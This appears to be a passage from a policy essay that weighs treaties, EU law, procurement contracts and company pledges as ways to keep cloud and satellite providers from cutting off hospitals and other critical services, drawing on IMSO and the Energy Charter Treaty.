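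The register of hospitals would be the most dangerous secret to leak, because it would show an attacker which data centres to disable to stop a country's health service. Denmark should therefore keep the full list and give the secretariat only totals. The provider would also want to protect its network design and its other customers' data. Inspectors could read the affected account's records on the provider's premises, much as nuclear inspectors read sensitive design information at American plants.

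#### If the home state orders the cut-off

IMSO's model agreement excuses failures from unforeseeable causes beyond the company's control, but it does not expressly address an order from the company's own government. A company could argue that a sanctions order was such a cause, and it would then have to notify IMSO and try to resume the service.

The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement on energy trade and investment, addresses this problem for pipelines and power lines that cross a country. Stănescu reproduces the relevant article in *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty*. Until the treaty's dispute procedure has ended, a transit country in a dispute may not interrupt the flow or "require any entity subject to its jurisdiction" to do so. The last sentence of the illustrative clause follows this model.

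The panel could reasonably start its review with the dispute procedure. Governments adopted binding conciliation rules for transit disputes in 1998 with input from industry, according to the Energy Charter Conference's *Commentary to the Rules Concerning the Conduct of Conciliation of Transit Disputes* (2016). But the Energy Charter Treaty did not prevent a dispute between Russia and Ukraine from stopping Russian gas deliveries through Ukraine for about two weeks in January 2009. In 2016 the conference was still encouraging members to consider conciliation. The United States never joined the treaty.

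American sanctions officials would have to put the promise into practice. The Treasury already issues general licences that let companies supply food and medicine despite sanctions, and it could issue a similar one for protected hospitals. The provider could then lawfully keep the Danish account open even if the hospital's owner came under sanctions. The hospital would still need an isolated backup, because a president could revoke the licence and winning in arbitration months later would not help the patients.

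A treaty would be even harder to uphold in wartime, because a power grid supplies barracks as well as hospitals, and a government at war would be unlikely to let its companies keep the enemy's grid running. Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that complete bans have generally survived wars better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. An unconditional rule for hospitals, which the laws of war already protect, might therefore last longer than one that also covers grids and needs many exceptions.

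Lamberth and Scharre also warn about rules that states can break by accident. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but this restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Cloud services fail by accident fairly often. The panel would have to distinguish these failures from deliberate cut-offs before another government retaliated.

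### Two other duties: security standards and capacity caps

A treaty could instead require operators to meet security standards, as Carnegie's proposal would, or cap the number of chips or satellites they own. The table compares these duties with the illustrative clause.

| | Notice before withdrawal | Security standards | Cap on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators declare | Protected accounts and suspensions | Safeguards and security incidents | Chips or satellites, and where they are |
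| Who can check | Customers, national regulators and a small secretariat | National regulators and auditors | International inspectors; trackers for satellites |
| How a breach shows | Service stops, but the cause may be unclear | An audit finds a weakness, or an attacker does | The count is too high, or someone finds a hidden site |
| Secrets at risk | Which services depend on which data centres | Unrepaired weaknesses | Locations, and possibly customers' work |
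| The home state's likely view | Opposed to limits on its sanctions | Fairly favourable, since it wants secure systems too | Opposed unless its rivals accept the same cap |

Security standards would be the easiest rules to agree on, and they would prevent some failures. But they would not stop a provider that passed every audit from closing a hospital's account.

A cap is the easiest rule to inspect. Listing the sites would also have precedent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A cap on AI training at least addresses the activity that worries its supporters, but a cap on ordinary cloud and satellite services would mostly leave customers with less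 capacity. Limiting one company's market share could give those customers more alternatives, but competition authorities can do that without a treaty.

### The obstacles, in order of weight

The biggest obstacle to a treaty is that an operator's home state wants to keep its freedom to act. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Governments may value the power to cut off a service much as they value such a technology.

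Reciprocity would also do little to persuade the United States. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 that found states kept to the laws of war mainly when they expected the enemy to answer violations in kind. Few American hospitals depend on a foreign cloud, so the United States would give up a threat that other countries can hardly make against it.

The best reply is that American companies may lose foreign customers who fear being cut off, and the US government supported Iridium when a new market required international oversight. Governments' interests can also change. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control between rivals. It is therefore worth having a draft treaty ready, but this is no reason to expect one to be adopted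 soon.

The next obstacle is that inspectors may have nothing to count. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) says that many new technologies can't be counted or usefully inspected on site. It recommends informal commitments for many of them, because governments can agree on these faster and change them more easily. But informal commitments usually lack verification, and governments can abandon them just as easily.

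For a rule on withdrawing service, this obstacle is smaller than it looks. Customers can measure whether a service is working, and IMSO oversees satellite companies without limiting how many satellites they own. The obstacle remains serious for rules on software.

Secrecy ranks third because engineers and negotiators have sometimes found ways around it. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls for control over what monitoring devices collect, and Daley's filterability rule builds on this. A camera fixed at low resolution gives more control than one whose resolution its owner can raise. But to prove that the resolution is fixed, the inspecting country may have to reveal how its equipment works, which it may also want to keep secret.

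Rival governments could assign inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether each side is complying. They would have to trust that body to report violations and keep out spies, and they might not after the CIA's activities in Iraq. Inspectors would need much less information to check compliance with the illustrative clause than to check AI training, so secrecy would be less of a problem.

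Technology may also change faster than a treaty can. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas released from projectiles, and Germany then released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers, which has worked better so far, covers weapons designed to blind people permanently and does not mention a laser's power. A clause about keeping a hospital's records available would still apply if the type of server changed. Definitions still need updating, and IMSO's agreements do this by referring to the IMO's technical rules, including any later amendments.

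Weak enforcement is a lesser problem than these only because much of it results from the home state's attitude. Governments may also hesitate to punish violations even when they can prove them. A National Institute for Public Policy (2026) paper argues that Washington is typically reluctant to take serious action on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The institute has long opposed most such agreements, but the criticism has some merit, because a government that has spent years negotiating a treaty has good reason not to declare it a failure.

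A treaty could include smaller penalties that governments are more willing to use. IMSO starts with a confidential warning letter, moves to a formal finding of non-compliance, and can then recommend that the IMO suspend or withdraw its recognition of the service. This last step works because shipowners can choose another recognised operator. A hospital can't change its cloud provider as quickly, so expelling a provider could harm the people the treaty was meant to protect. Governments could instead bar the provider from new public contracts while requiring it to keep existing services running.

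Governments could also use the rules for censorship. The ITU's constitution recognises each state's "sovereign right" to regulate its telecommunications and has articles on stopping and suspending services. A government that shuts down the internet during protests might describe its police network as an emergency service and demand that a foreign company keep it running. It might also demand a register of users in the name of protecting them.

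Censorship ranks last among the dangers because careful wording can prevent much of it. The clause could cover ambulances and fire brigades but not police or security forces. It could impose a duty to keep services running without giving governments any new power to order shutdowns. It could also limit the register to institutions, so that no private person's terminal appears on it. If negotiators left these limits out to win more signatures, censorship would rank much higher.

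### National law, contracts, pledges and seats

The same tests apply to measures that need no new treaty. National and European law does best on checking compliance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers technology companies that European banks depend on. Financial supervisors can inspect the most important of these companies and impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies for this oversight, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

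This is the closest existing equivalent to treaty inspection of cloud companies, and the EU could extend it to the providers that hospitals use. Supervisors would see sensitive information, but they work under European confidentiality rules and do not report to rival governments. Outside the EU, they can inspect a site only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object. A European law cannot cancel an American sanctions order, although it can require hospitals to have a backup.

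Procurement contracts are quicker and bind the company directly. A health ministry can demand notice of a cut-off, a tested backup, and access to records afterwards. The ministry already knows what it has bought, so it needs no international declaration, and few outsiders have to see the details. A small country may have too little business to win such terms from a large provider. Several small countries could buy together, or an international body could sign on behalf of all its members, as IMSO does.

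IMSO's model agreement contains terms that health ministries could copy. The companies pay for their own oversight, and an arbitrator in London can make binding decisions. A company may not voluntarily close down unless it is insolvent, and even then must first consult IMSO about finding a successor to keep the service running. But IMSO keeps its warning letters confidential, which would be bad for hospitals that need time to find another provider. A contract also would not protect a company from criminal penalties in its home country.

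Company pledges are the easiest to obtain, and the home state has little reason to object because they do not restrict it. An outside auditor would make them more credible, particularly if customers chose the auditor and could read the results. The auditor could check whether a provider had kept its notice periods and whether the backups worked, but could not compel the provider to restore an account. A company under financial pressure might drop the pledge, and a sanctions order would override it.

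Jarnecki and Mott's idea of giving companies seats in international bodies performs worst on these tests. The ITU already admits companies as Sector Members, who its constitution says have "well-defined rights and obligations". Seats would help negotiators avoid impractical rules and give companies early warning of what governments want, but they would not by themselves require declarations, inspections or penalties. Inmarsat may attend IMSO's assembly as an observer and speak about its agreement, but that agreement also requires it to keep the distress service running. A cloud company with a vote but no such agreement would gain influence over the rules and could still disconnect the hospital.
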